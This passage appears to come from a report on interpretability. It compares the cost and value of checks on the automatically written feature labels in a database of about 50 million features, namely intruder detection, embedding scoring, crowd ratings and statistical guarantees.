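A second guarantee, that the set contains the right label, is weaker. It assumes that the right label is on the list and beats every other label by a fixed margin. The proof treats the resamples as independent although they all come from the same data, and the formula differs between the main text and the appendix.

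### What a large database could afford

The table compares the checks for a database of 50 million labelled features, roughly the size of Neuronpedia in 2025. The first two costs are rough estimates based on the prices that Paulo and colleagues reported for detection and embedding. The estimate for intruder detection assumes 100 trials per feature, which use about five times as much text as detection.

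| Check | What a good result shows | Cost per feature | Cost for 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection by a language model | The active snippets share a visible pattern | About 3 cents | About $1.5 million |
| Example embedding scoring | The active snippets resemble one another | About 0.05 cents | About $25,000 |
| Crowd ratings | The label, as people read it, predicts activation | $2.16 | $108 million |
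| Statistical guarantee | The sample was large enough to choose between the labels on a list | Depends on who judges the inputs | Depends on who judges the inputs |

Example embedding scoring is cheap enough to run on every entry, and a well-funded project might be able to afford intruder detection on every entry too. Both could flag features with no visible pattern, the main problem in Meng and colleagues' hand check, but neither would find a wrong label on a feature with a clear pattern. A flag should not lead to deletion, because some flagged features may be output features.

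Crowd ratings are practical only for a sample. Rating 1,000 randomly chosen labels would cost about as much as the image study and would estimate the share of acceptable labels to within about three percentage points, not counting rating errors. Text would probably cost more, since reading a snippet takes longer than looking at a picture, and few crowd workers could judge a label about a programming library. The resampling method added only about 30 per cent to CLIP-Dissect's running time, because the model's activations need computing only once. If a language model wrote the labels, each resample would need a new one, so 100 resamples would multiply the cost of labelling by 100.
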